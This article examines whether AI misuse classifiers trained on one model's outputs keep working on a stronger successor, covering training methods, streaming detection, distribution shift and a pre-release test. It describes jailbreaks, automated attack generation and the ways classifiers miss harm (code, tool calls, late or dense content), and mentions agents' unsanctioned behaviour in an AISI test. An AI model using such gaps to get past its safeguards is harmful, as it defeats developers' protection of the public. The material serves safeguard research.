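# Whether misuse classifiers trained on one AI model's outputs still work on a stronger successor

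## How misuse classifiers are trained and where the old model enters

A misuse classifier is a program that screens the requests people send to an AI model, or the model's answers, and flags those that could help someone do serious harm. Developers run classifiers alongside the model because training it to refuse harmful requests is not enough on its own. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are phrasings and tricks that get a model to answer anyway. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single prompting methods that get past a system's safeguards on most harmful questions in a field, because anyone attempting something as complicated as a chemical weapon needs many good answers in a row.

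Most misuse classifiers are themselves language models. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) distinguishes models that developers only prompt to look for misuse from models that they fine-tune for that single task, which means training them further on labelled examples. Fine-tuning requires a large amount of harmful text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has an AI model write that text, so the classifier learns what harmful text looks like when that particular model writes it.

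When a developer has a more capable model ready to replace an old one, it has to decide whether its current classifier can guard the successor, or whether to change the classifier's settings, retrain it or delay the release. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stricter protection for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it had found the model clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the evaluations its safety policy relies on and could not rule out that the model needed that protection. The stakes of such decisions are now higher. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, has the hacking abilities of a model that Anthropic had decided in April not to release to the public. Classifiers are the main safeguard keeping ordinary users from those abilities.

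### What each classifier reads

The guarded model is the AI model whose inputs and outputs the classifier screens. An input classifier reads only the user's request. An output classifier reads only the guarded model's answer, usually token by token as the model writes it (a token is a word or a piece of one). An exchange classifier reads the request and answer together. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes in the guarded model's internal numerical states instead of text. The model already computes these states as it writes.

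Anthropic first used an input classifier and an output classifier together, then replaced both with an exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that a request and an answer can each look harmless alone but not together, for instance when the user has set up a code in which harmless words stand for dangerous ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reused their ordinary input classifier as the exchange classifier with no special training.

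How much a classifier gains from seeing the answer as well as the request depends partly on how the gain is measured. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports a test on 6,998 pairs of request and answer, 3.56% of them harmful. It measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing would score about 0.036 on this data and a perfect classifier would score 1. A fine-tuned version of Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, scored 0.052 when it saw only the request and 0.885 when it also saw the answer. The gap probably overstates the benefit of seeing the answer somewhat, because the classifier was trained on complete pairs and then tested on requests alone. A classifier trained only on requests might score higher than 0.052.

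Replacing the guarded model affects these designs differently. The input classifier still processes text that people write, which changes only if people start asking the successor for different things. Output and exchange classifiers process the successor's own writing from the first day. This is the usual cause of distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it processes in use.

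### Counting hits and false alarms

Each of these classifiers returns a score, and the system blocks or reroutes any exchange that scores above a threshold the developer picks. Rerouting is usually a fallback, meaning the system sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

Two rates describe how well a classifier does at a given threshold. The detection rate (also called recall or true-positive rate) is the share of harmful completions that it flags. A harmful completion is an answer that gives real help towards a serious harm the developer wants to prevent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the classifier flags. The counts below are invented.

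| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful completions | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless exchanges | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Here the detection rate is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%, and the false-positive rate is 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Suppose the developer puts a successor behind the same classifier at the same threshold, and the classifier flags 900 of the successor's 1,000 harmful completions. Detection has fallen by only five percentage points, but the number of harmful completions that reach users has doubled from 50 to 100. The false-positive rate may not have changed. Users complain about false positives (the Fable 5 article describes asking that model "What is protein?" and getting the fallback), but they are unlikely to report harmful completions they receive.

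### From written rules to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's training method, omitting some details for security. The method starts with a constitution, a written list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the chemicals under the tightest international control, and with evading the rules on buying them. The permitted list is much longer and covers household chemicals and school chemistry. It also includes counterfeiting and hacking, because this classifier is meant to block only chemical weapons content and leave other crimes to other safeguards. Adding examples from the permitted list improved robustness by over 40%.

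Sharma and colleagues then used a helpful-only model, one trained to be helpful but not to refuse, as the generator that writes the synthetic examples. It writes requests across the constitution's categories, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or drifts off the subject. A refusal labeled "harmful" would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful, so the researchers prompted another language model to filter them out.

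The developers then create more examples by translating the existing ones into other languages, having a language model paraphrase them, varying the system prompt, rewriting requests in the style of known jailbreaks, and combining several of these changes in one example. Because these changes are meant to preserve meaning, augmentation is good at covering many ways of saying the same thing, but it doesn't add facts that were missing from the generator's answers.

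Automated attacks are another source of training data. A helpful-only model receives descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and writes new attacks, first outlining the whole conversation and then writing it turn by turn. An attack enters the training set only if it gets a harmful answer from a target system and that answer overlaps enough with what a helpful-only model says when asked the same question plainly. The overlap check was added because many early attacks counted as successes without getting the question answered, and training on them made the classifiers worse. Sharma and colleagues balanced the successful attacks with a nearly equal number of harmless questions on the same dangerous topics. The attacks and harmless questions together made up less than 2% of the training samples, so most of what the classifier learns about harm comes from the generator's answers and their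 rewordings.

To keep false positives down, the developers also add a fixed pool of harmless material from outside contractors, not from customers' conversations. They then fine-tune the two classifiers in different ways. The input classifier is trained by next-token prediction. It reads a template containing a task description, the conversation and a request for a verdict, and learns to continue with the right verdict. The output classifier has a linear value head, a small extra layer that turns the classifier's internal state at each token into one number. Next-token prediction worked better for both classifiers in a direct comparison, but Sharma and colleagues kept the value head for outputs because it made it simpler to judge an answer while the guarded model is still writing it.

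The last step is to set the thresholds. For the chemical-weapons classifiers, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of input and output thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attempts in a set of jailbreaks while staying within limits on false positives. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, the classifiers could raise the false-positive rate by at most half a percentage point over that of the unguarded system.

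### Judging an answer before it is finished

An output classifier that waited for the end of an answer would either hold up every reply or let the harm through first. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained theirs to predict, from the opening tokens, whether the whole answer will be harmful. Write the answer as tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$, and let $y$ be 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The training loss is

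$$
\mathcal{L}(y,t_{1:T})=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big).
$$

The sum runs over every prefix of the answer. At each prefix, the classifier gives a probability $p$ that the full answer is harmful. The binary cross-entropy (BCE) term is $-\log p$ if the answer is harmful and $-\log(1-p)$ if it is not. The other term is a language model's ordinary next-token-prediction loss, and its weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly it regularises training.

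The label describes the whole answer, but training also penalizes the classifier for wrong predictions early on, such as at the third word. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the training answers with a certain opening turn out harmful. If the classifier assigns that opening a probability $p$ of harm, its average loss there is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p=q$. Hypothetically, if 30% of the answers with that opening were harmful, the best score for it would be 0.3. The value of $q$ depends on how answers in the training data tend to continue, and for harmful answers that mostly means how the generator tends to continue. A successor that opens its harmful answers the way the generator opened its harmless ones would get low early scores, and the classifier would have to detect the harm later in the text.

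That calculation fits the simpler of the two ways in which Sharma and colleagues computed $p$, with each position scored by itself. In use a stopped stream stays stopped, so what counts is the highest score so far. They moved gradually from one to the other during training:

$$
p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})=(1-\omega)\,\sigma\big(z(t_{1:T'})\big)+\omega\max_{\tau\le T'}\sigma\big(z(t_{1:\tau})\big).
$$

Here $z$ is the raw output of the value head, $\sigma$ maps it to between 0 and 1, and $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Starting with the maximum would make training unstable, since only the highest-scoring token would be corrected. Once training uses the maximum, $p=q$ no longer holds exactly, though the scores still depend on which openings the training data contained.

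Sharma and colleagues tested whether the output classifier stops harmful answers soon enough. They took about 10,000 jailbreak attempts and cut each blocked answer at the token where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold. In 117 cases (1.17% of the attempts), the text before the cut was already harmful. The surrounding software also has to stop the answer once the classifier flags it. In an earlier bug-bounty programme, in which Anthropic offered invited outsiders money for breaking a prototype, an implementation error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

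Cunningham and colleagues met the problem of shared openings again when they trained activation probes. If two answers begin with the same harmless passage and only one goes on to cause harm, plain cross-entropy pushes the score for that passage towards 0.5. They averaged the probe's raw score over a window of 16 tokens, giving $\bar z_t$, and then weighted the loss at each position by

$$
w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)},
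$$

where $\tau$ is now a temperature, which they set to 1. Positions that the probe considers harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can call a harmless opening harmless without penalty even when the answer later turns bad. A confident alarm in a harmless answer, by contrast, gets a heavy weight and costs a lot.

### Where a particular model enters

A specific AI model affects this process in four roles: the generator, the base model that the developer fine-tunes into the classifier, the guarded model, and the source of the standard graders use to judge an answer harmful. These roles are easy to confuse because one company's models, sometimes a single model, fill all of them. Sharma and colleagues built two main systems that fill these roles differently. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, gives the dates of the guarded models.

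| Place | Prototype for human attackers | Chemical-weapons system | If the developer swaps only the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | A helpful-only model | A helpful-only model | No change |
| Base of the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, pretraining only | No change |
| Guarded model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) (October 2024) | The successor takes over |
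| Grading standard | Answers from helpful-only models | Answers from helpful-only models | No change |

The model that generates the training examples determines what the classifier learns to recognize as harmful text. Other models filter out refusals, paraphrase text and write attacks. The model that the automated attacks are tested against also shapes the training data, because attacks that fail against it are left out. A stronger successor may be vulnerable to different attacks.

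A classifier relies on its base model's knowledge, so it has trouble judging chemistry beyond that knowledge. Sharma and colleagues suspected this was why their classifiers raised false alarms on very hard chemistry questions. They also found that the base model should come straight from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before anyone trains it as an assistant. Assistant training introduces its own standards of harm. For instance, it may teach a model to treat all discussion of explosives as harmful, when the constitution requires a finer distinction.

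The grading standard is the easiest of the four to overlook. Sharma and colleagues had a language model use several helpful-only answers to each test question to list the points a harmful answer would contain. They counted a jailbreak as successful if it recovered enough of those points. Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 also compared each answer with one from an internal model without safeguards. If the reference answers come from the old model, the successor's answers are graded against what the old model knew, which also affects any detection rate the developer computes from those grades.

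In the prototype, classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they started with the same knowledge as the model whose answers they judged. The chemical-weapons system used classifiers built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and still stopped more than 95% of the test attacks, which is decent evidence that a classifier need not match the guarded model in size. It is weaker evidence that an old classifier will work on a successor model, because Sharma and colleagues changed more than the guarded model between the two systems. They also changed the constitution, the classifiers' base model, the amount of training data and the augmentations, and they set the new thresholds with the new guarded model already in place. Someone who keeps an old classifier and replaces only the guarded model makes none of these other changes and does not reset the thresholds.

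Cunningham and colleagues come closer to the question in a footnote. They compared an older pair of classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an exchange classifier guarding Claude Opus 4, and wrote that they did not expect the difference in guarded models to matter much, because the system's robustness depends mostly on the classifier's. That assumption is reasonable for comparing two designs, but it can't settle whether a classifier will work on a successor, because the classifier's own robustness might change when a different model writes the text. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), written for the release of Opus 4, is more cautious about carrying results over, and warns that attack tests on earlier classifiers do not guarantee the same robustness in the deployed ones, which are smaller and have to raise fewer false alarms.

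An activation probe is a set of weights fitted to one network's internal numbers, so it is tied to the guarded model much more closely than a classifier that reads text. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on the internal states of Claude Sonnet 4, using labels from a classifier they had also fine-tuned from Sonnet 4. (Labels taken directly from the synthetic data worked about equally well.) Their production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its probe reads that model's states. The numbers in the same positions generally mean something else in another network, so a developer who changes the guarded model has to fit a new probe before the system will work at all. By contrast, a text classifier still returns a score for each of the successor's answers, so nothing alerts the developer if the scores have become less reliable.

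## How a stronger model's harmful text can differ

A text classifier still returns scores after a new model replaces the old one, so a developer who wants to predict where those scores will mislead has to examine how the new model's text differs. A successor's harmful completions can differ from those the classifier was trained on in wording and layout, detail, length, substance, and where they appear. Each difference can lower or raise detection. To stay harmless, the examples in this section treat working instructions for baking sourdough bread as the forbidden content. The classifier was trained on an older model's recipes and now has to screen recipes from a model with far more baking knowledge.

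### Phrasing and format

A stronger model can give the same harmful instructions in a different format. For example, the older model might write numbered steps, while its successor tends to write paragraphs or tables of times and temperatures. Detection falls if the classifier learned to associate harm with the numbered steps rather than with the content of the instructions.

Models' writing habits differ enough for a classifier to tell them apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave five chat models from 2024 the same prompts and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. It was right on 97.1% of answers it had not seen before, compared with 20% for guessing. In a similar test on four smaller open models, telling the models to write one short paragraph lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%, and forbidding all formatting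 lowered it to 91.4%. Shuffling the words of each answer made little difference, so much of what distinguishes a model is which words it uses. Accuracy stayed above 90% even after another model had paraphrased or translated the answers.

A successor usually comes from the same developer as the old model, so comparisons within one model family are more relevant. Accuracy in telling apart four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 dropped to 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. For pairs of sizes, accuracy ranged from 63.1% (14 and 32 billion parameters) to 85.5% (14 and 72 billion). These models are from one generation and were answering ordinary prompts, so the results are only a rough guide to how much a successor's harmful writing will differ from the old model's.

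A misuse classifier may not rely on differences between two models' writing, even if a classifier can tell them apart, but there is some evidence that it can. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an open exchange classifier trained partly on matched pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless answer to the same request. In an early version, different models wrote the two answers. The classifier's accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, rose by only 0.16 points on six public benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of that gap to the classifier having learned to recognise which model wrote each answer. They then had one model write both answers in every pair. Anthropic's method also uses one helpful-only model for harmful and harmless answers, which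 should prevent that shortcut, but the classifier still sees only one model's style of harmful text.

Opening words matter especially for a streaming classifier, which has little other text to use at the start of a response. Sun and colleagues could identify which model wrote a text from its first token alone about half the time.

The effect of greater fluency on detection is harder to predict. Sharma and colleagues found, to their surprise, that their output classifiers did better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than on familiar ones. One of their explanations is that the unfamiliar jailbreaks made the guarded model less able to write a reasonable answer, and its poor answers looked suspicious. A successor that stays fluent under the same jailbreaks would not show that sign. But classifiers are trained mostly on text like clean, conventional recipes, so a successor that writes one where the older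 model wrote a muddled answer could be easier to catch.

### More detail and greater length

A stronger model's instructions can be more specific. For example, an older model's bread recipe might call only for baking the dough in a hot oven until done, while its successor's gives the temperature, the proportion of water to flour and the feel of the dough at each stage. This added detail is the best reason to expect detection to rise. Harmful and harmless texts on one subject share most of their vocabulary, but Lenin and colleagues list operational specificity among the differences between them. More quantities and an explicit order of steps therefore give the classifier more to recognise.

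A classifier can miss a stronger model's harmful text if the harmful answers it was trained on were vague. The most technical passages in its training data may then have been harmless, such as answers to advanced but permitted questions, and it may have learned to treat dense technical detail as a sign of legitimate work. Expert writing also leaves out what experts take for granted, as when a baker's formula lists ingredients as percentages of flour weight without mentioning bread.

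Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports that models' answers to benchmark questions are getting longer. If harmful completions follow that trend, a streaming classifier has more chances to flag them, because its verdict is final once any score crosses the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier catches each harmful passage with probability 0.6. It would flag a completion with one such passage 60% of the time and a completion with three $1-0.4^3$, or 93.6%, of the time, if the chances were independent. They seldom are, because a classifier that misses a subject once tends to miss it again. Long harmless answers also have more chances to trigger false alarms.

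Classifiers can process only a limited amount of text. Lenin and colleagues trained theirs on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer answers, it scores one window at the start and another at the end, which together cover about twice that length, so the middle of a very long answer goes unscored. Harm that begins late is a separate difficulty. In their first training set, 97.8% of harmful answers were harmful from the first token, because compliant generators tend to start answering at once. If a successor wrote several pages of harmless background before the harmful content, a classifier trained on that set would have seen few similar examples.

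A classifier can also miss very short answers. A capable model may answer a precise question with a single number. The multilingual version of HaloGuard raises an alarm only after three high-scoring tokens in a row, so it cannot flag an answer of one or two tokens.

### Content the generator did not know

The successor recommends scalding part of the flour before mixing, a technique that appears in none of the older model's recipes or their paraphrases.

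A classifier weaker than the writer may be unable to tell whether such content is accurate, or may miss its significance even when it can. Given baking advice, for example, it may not know whether scalding flour works or ruins the dough. Or it may recognise that the advice is sound but treat it as a passing remark, when it fixes the fault that spoiled every previous loaf. The second failure would worry a safety team more in chemistry than in baking, because one correction in chemistry can matter more than pages of background.

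A classifier may still catch harmful content of a kind that was missing from its training data. New content usually appears alongside familiar content, as scalded flour does with dough, yeast and ovens in a bread recipe. The technique may also have appeared in the pretraining data of the classifier's base model, even though it never appeared in the generator's outputs. Unfamiliar material can also raise scores, as seems to have happened when Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged very hard chemistry. Those higher scores catch some harmful completions, but they also affect harmless users with advanced questions.

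### Reasoning text, code and tool calls

A stronger model often does more than write a reply. It may reason at length first, write a program that calculates the flour and water for any size of loaf, or call a tool that orders ingredients and sets the oven. A classifier that never receives the reasoning, code or tool calls will detect no harmful content in them, however well it works on ordinary replies.

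A classifier that receives a model's reasoning, code and tool calls may still misjudge them. Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard on final answers alone, and they regard several hundred tokens of reasoning about a harmful request, ending in a refusal, as a different input distribution. Such reasoning may discuss the requested instructions in detail without providing them, which can cause false alarms, or it may contain the full instructions before the refusal. They also leave tool calls out of scope unless the text appears in the answer. Code may express the instructions only through variable names and arithmetic, and a tool call may contain one step of a plan whose other steps are elsewhere.

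Detection could still improve where the output includes reasoning text or code comments. Reasoning text may state a purpose that the final answer leaves out, and a classifier that reads it could then have evidence before the answer begins. Comments in code often explain what each line is for.

### When the right label changes

Most of these differences leave the correct label of any given text alone. Working bread instructions are forbidden as numbered steps and equally forbidden as a table. Statisticians call this covariate shift: the texts change, but the right label for each stays the same. With $x$ for the text, $y$ for its label, $S$ for the old model's data (the source) and $T$ for the successor's (the target), *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) writes the assumption as

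$$
p_S(y\mid x)=p_T(y\mid x).
$$

In concept shift, the correct label for similar text changes. Suppose the older model's instructions for making one kind of poison always got the proportions wrong, so nobody could use them, and the developer labelled them harmless. The successor's instructions look almost the same but get the proportions right, so the correct label is now "harmful".

A recipe with different proportions is a different text, so anyone who could check the proportions would see only covariate shift. But if a classifier can't tell the two recipes apart, it treats them as the same kind of answer, and the correct label for that kind has changed. Concept shift therefore depends partly on the classifier's knowledge, so a classifier weaker than the model that wrote the text is more exposed to it.

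Whether old labels still fit a stronger model's answers also depends on how the developer assigned them. The chemical-weapons constitution that Sharma and colleagues published forbids conversations by subject and makes no exception for wrong answers, although it permits very basic or vague information. Under rules like these, a detailed but faulty answer already counts as harmful, so its label need not change when a better model corrects the faults. A developer that labels answers by whether they would help someone cause harm has to revisit those labels.

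Concept shift is harder to detect from the classifier's behaviour than a visible change in the texts, which often changes the distribution of scores too. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested monitors that detect such changes in scores. How quickly they raised an alarm varied with the combination of classifier and shift, though the size of that effect depended heavily on how Leong treated missing detections. Leong also cautions that the tests measured changes in scores, not loss of accuracy. If the successor's correct recipes get the same low scores as the older model's faulty ones, the scores won't reveal that the classifier is missing more harmful text.

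### Adding up the types

A developer can turn these expectations into a forecast by sorting harmful completions into types. If $\pi_k$ is the share of harmful completions that belong to type $k$, and $d_k$ is the detection rate on that type, then overall detection is

$$
D=\sum_k \pi_k d_k .
$$

The numbers in the following example are invented. The classifier and its detection rate on each type stay the same when the model changes.

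| Type of harmful completion | Detection rate | Old model: share | Old model: misses per 1,000 | Successor: share | Successor: misses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short recipes in prose | 99% | 70% | 7 | 40% | 4 |
| Long technical guides | 95% | 25% | 12.5 | 40% | 20 |
| Recipes inside code | 80% | 5% | 10 | 20% | 40 |
| All types | | 100% | 29.5 | 100% | 64 |

Overall detection falls from 97.05% to 93.6%. Misses more than double, and nearly two thirds of them now come from code. If the three kinds of text had instead made up 90%, 8% and 2% of the total, the same classifier would have detected 98.3%, so a change of model can also raise detection.

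In practice the rates on each type may move too. Writing the successor's values with a prime, the change splits exactly into two parts:

$$
D'-D=\sum_k(\pi'_k-\pi_k)\,d_k+\sum_k\pi'_k\,(d'_k-d_k).
$$

The developer can estimate the first sum from existing test results and a sample of the successor's harmful completions sorted by type. Estimating the second sum requires running the classifier on the successor's text. If detection on code fell from 80% to 60% in the example, the second sum would lower overall detection by another four percentage points, to 89.6%. Existing tests provide no detection rate for a type of harmful text that the old model never produced. If 5% of harmful completions appear somewhere the classifier does not read, overall detection can't exceed 95%.

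Users also partly determine the share of each type. Someone who discovers that recipes inside code get through more often will ask only for those, and the detection rate for that person will be 80%, whatever the average is. A forecast should therefore include the rate for each type as well as the overall rate.

### A bound from domain-adaptation theory

Learning theory has a general result about classifiers that meet data from a new source. It comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. In the notation of *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), it reads

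$$
\epsilon_T(h)\le\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\beta .
$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, which belongs to a family of classifiers $\mathcal H$. Its error rate is $\epsilon_S(h)$ on the old model's text and $\epsilon_T(h)$ on the successor's. Any two classifiers in the family disagree at some rate on the old text and at some rate on the new text. The middle term, half the divergence $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$, is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs. The last term, $\beta$, is the smallest combined error on both sets of text that any single classifier in the family could achieve.

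To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\beta$. On the successor's text, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on that text is at most their disagreement rate on the old text plus half the divergence. On the old text, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

The guarantee rarely yields a usable number, mainly because the divergence between two models' writing is large. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) relates this divergence to the accuracy of a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell the two sources apart. If a discriminator from the same family is right with probability $a$ on equal numbers of texts, half the divergence, which is the guarantee's middle term, is at least $2a-1$. Sun and colleagues reached 85.5%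 accuracy on two sizes of Qwen2.5, which would make this term 0.71 or more. For a classifier with 1% error on the old text, the guarantee would then limit error on the new text to 72% at best. Even the pair of models they found hardest to tell apart, at 63.1% accuracy, would add at least 26 percentage points. These figures come from ordinary prompts, but nothing suggests that they would be close to zero for harmful text.

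The bound is loose because it covers the worst case. The divergence includes every difference that some classifier in the family could detect, even one unrelated to harm, such as how often certain adverbs appear.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that when the last term, $\beta$, is large, no classifier in the family does well on both sources, even if the divergence is zero. Concept shift affects this term, and *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a New Divergence Measure* (2014) gives a related bound with a separate term for differences in labelling. To estimate either term, the developer needs correctly labelled text from the successor, which it could instead use to measure detection directly.

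Finally, the bound covers all errors together, and because harmful completions are rare, a classifier can miss every one and still have a low overall error rate. With the invented counts used earlier to explain detection rates (1,000 harmful completions among 101,000 exchanges), a classifier that missed all 1,000 and still raised its 100 false alarms would have an overall error rate of about 1.1%. A developer could apply the bound to harmful completions alone, but the divergence would still be large.

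### Leakage before the halt

A classifier can flag the same share of harmful completions from a successor as from the original model and still let more harm through. In a streaming system, the user has already seen any harmful text the model wrote before the classifier halted it. The amount of harmful information leaked is roughly the number of harmful tokens shown multiplied by the useful content per token.

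Suppose the halt comes 20 tokens after the harm begins. If the older model gives one usable detail every 40 tokens, the user gets half a detail on average. A successor that gives one every 10 tokens conveys two. Both answers count as detected. At its worst, the 128-token fault in Anthropic's bug-bounty programme would have leaked about three details from the older model and nearly 13 from the successor. (The densities are invented.)

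*SentGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that checks an answer as its sentences accumulate. On five test sets, it first flagged answers as unsafe after between 4.67% and 26.69% of their tokens. Combining those percentages with the average number of tokens saved suggests that it had processed about 16 to 23 tokens by then in every set, whether the typical answer ran to 90 tokens or 470. If the same held for a successor's answers, greater length alone would let little more harmful text through before the flag, but greater density would let through a good deal more harmful content.

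Higher density may also shorten the delay, since a more explicit opening gives the classifier stronger evidence. Leakage falls only if the delay shrinks faster than the density grows. If a successor packed a whole procedure into one long sentence, a system that waits for the sentence to end would check it only after the whole procedure had been written.

Forecasting can also shorten the delay. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents a classifier that, like Anthropic's output classifier, learns to predict harm from a partial answer. The paper reports more timely interventions than with a comparable system trained to find where harm starts. The classifier's forecasts also depend on how the training answers tended to continue, so they may come too late for a different model's answers.

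An alarm that comes before any harm appears may be a response to the request rather than to the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested the first version of their classifier on 332 matched pairs of answers, one harmless and one that turned harmful only partway through. The median alarm on the harmful answers came 40 tokens before any harm appeared. But the classifier flagged both answers in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%, and never flagged the harmless one alone, so its output depended mostly on the request. Such a classifier might look stable when the guarded model changes, because it hardly uses the answer, but it would also block many harmless replies.

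Further training on matched pairs made the classifier take the answers into account, but there was a tradeoff. In an earlier round of that work, switching from a blend of the original and retrained classifiers to the retrained one alone raised a measure of mid-answer detection from 47.6% to 72.6% but lowered the average F1 score from 81.0 to 76.3. For the most severe harms, the paper recommends briefly buffering text before showing it to the user. The buffer has to cover the classifier's usual delay on the successor's writing, and each extra token also makes harmless users wait a little longer.

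## Measuring detection on the new model before release

Forecasts from old test results don't show how often the classifier flags harmful text that the successor writes. The developer can measure this before release if it has a version of the successor that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a release where this test matters, because the model came out in September 2026 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.

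*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve. Here that means writing down the largest acceptable fall in detection before anyone sees a result. A developer that sets the limit afterwards, with a launch date approaching, will be tempted to choose one that the result meets.

The test has eight steps:

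1. Obtain a helpful-only version of the successor and one of the old model.
2. Choose prompts from every category of the constitution, and add prompts by people who did not work from it.
3. Have both models answer the same prompts under the same settings.
4. Remove refusals and answers that miss the question.
5. Grade the remaining answers for harmfulness.
6. Run the existing classifier on them, unchanged, at its deployed threshold.
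7. Compare detection on the two models' answers, overall and by type of text, length and format.
8. Have the successor answer a large set of harmless requests, and recompute the false-positive rate.

### Getting the successor to answer

The release version of the successor is a poor source of test answers because it refuses most harmful requests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes this problem in sets of harmful requests used to train monitors. Even after the researchers added harmful requests that the models had answered, refused requests made up at least 95% of the harmful examples for 14 of 15 models. A detection test built from such examples would mostly measure how the classifier scores refusals.

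Developers often already have a helpful-only version because they need one to measure dangerous abilities. For example, Anthropic reports in its Claude Opus 5 system card that it tested the helpful-only version's ability to run influence campaigns, a task the fully trained model kept refusing.

A helpful-only model can still perform below the successor's full ability. It may give vague answers where it once refused, or the training that removed its refusals may have damaged its knowledge. Its harmful text would then resemble the old model's, and the classifier would do well on text that is easier to detect than what it will face after release. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes a check Anthropic ran for a related purpose. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from two partially trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only snapshot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then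 graded each transcript for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, and low helpfulness.

The developer can grade its test answers in the same way. It can also compare the helpful-only and release versions on the same difficult but permitted questions. If the helpful-only version does worse, the developer can sample several answers to each prompt and keep the most complete, or train that version further. If the gap remains, a good detection rate applies only to text weaker than the release version can produce, and shouldn't count as a pass.

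The two versions may also differ in style. Evaluators can check this with the method Sun and colleagues used to tell models apart, training a classifier to distinguish the two versions' harmless answers. If the classifier does little better than guessing, the helpful-only version is probably a fair stand-in as far as style goes.

The final checkpoint, meaning the weights that will be released, may be ready only shortly before launch. The developer can prepare the prompts and grading on an earlier snapshot and run the whole test there. The developer should then repeat the test on the final checkpoint with a random subset of prompts, and with the whole set if the results differ. Repeating only the prompts whose answers the classifier missed would be misleading, because a model's answers vary between samples and some of those misses would disappear even if nothing had improved.

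The test also produces a collection of the text the classifier is meant to block. The two models, the grader and the classifier should therefore all run in one closed environment that exports only scores, lengths and text types. A few authorised experts can read the answers that need human judgement, and the developer should delete whatever it doesn't need for later tests. Sharma and colleagues chose target questions that were not themselves hazardous to share with the outsiders in their bug-bounty programme.

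Models that can take actions need stricter isolation during testing. AISI tested seven models on simulated computer networks with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off, and later published an incident report on the agents' unsanctioned behaviour. A detection test needs only text, so the developer can run it without internet access. If the classifier has to screen tool calls, the developer can simulate the tools.

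### Choosing the prompts

The classifier's training data came from the constitution, so test prompts generated from the constitution will resemble that data and omit any subject the constitution omits. The developer therefore also needs prompts written independently. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), experts on how people might cause harm write a representative set of harmful requests before anyone attacks the system. For this test, the experts should include questions that the old model could not answer well.

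A small set of questions can give a misleading result. Sharma and colleagues used ten in their bug-bounty programme. Only four reports got an answer to the hardest question with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, while over 30 did so on the easiest. The researchers recommend choosing questions that a malicious user would need answered.

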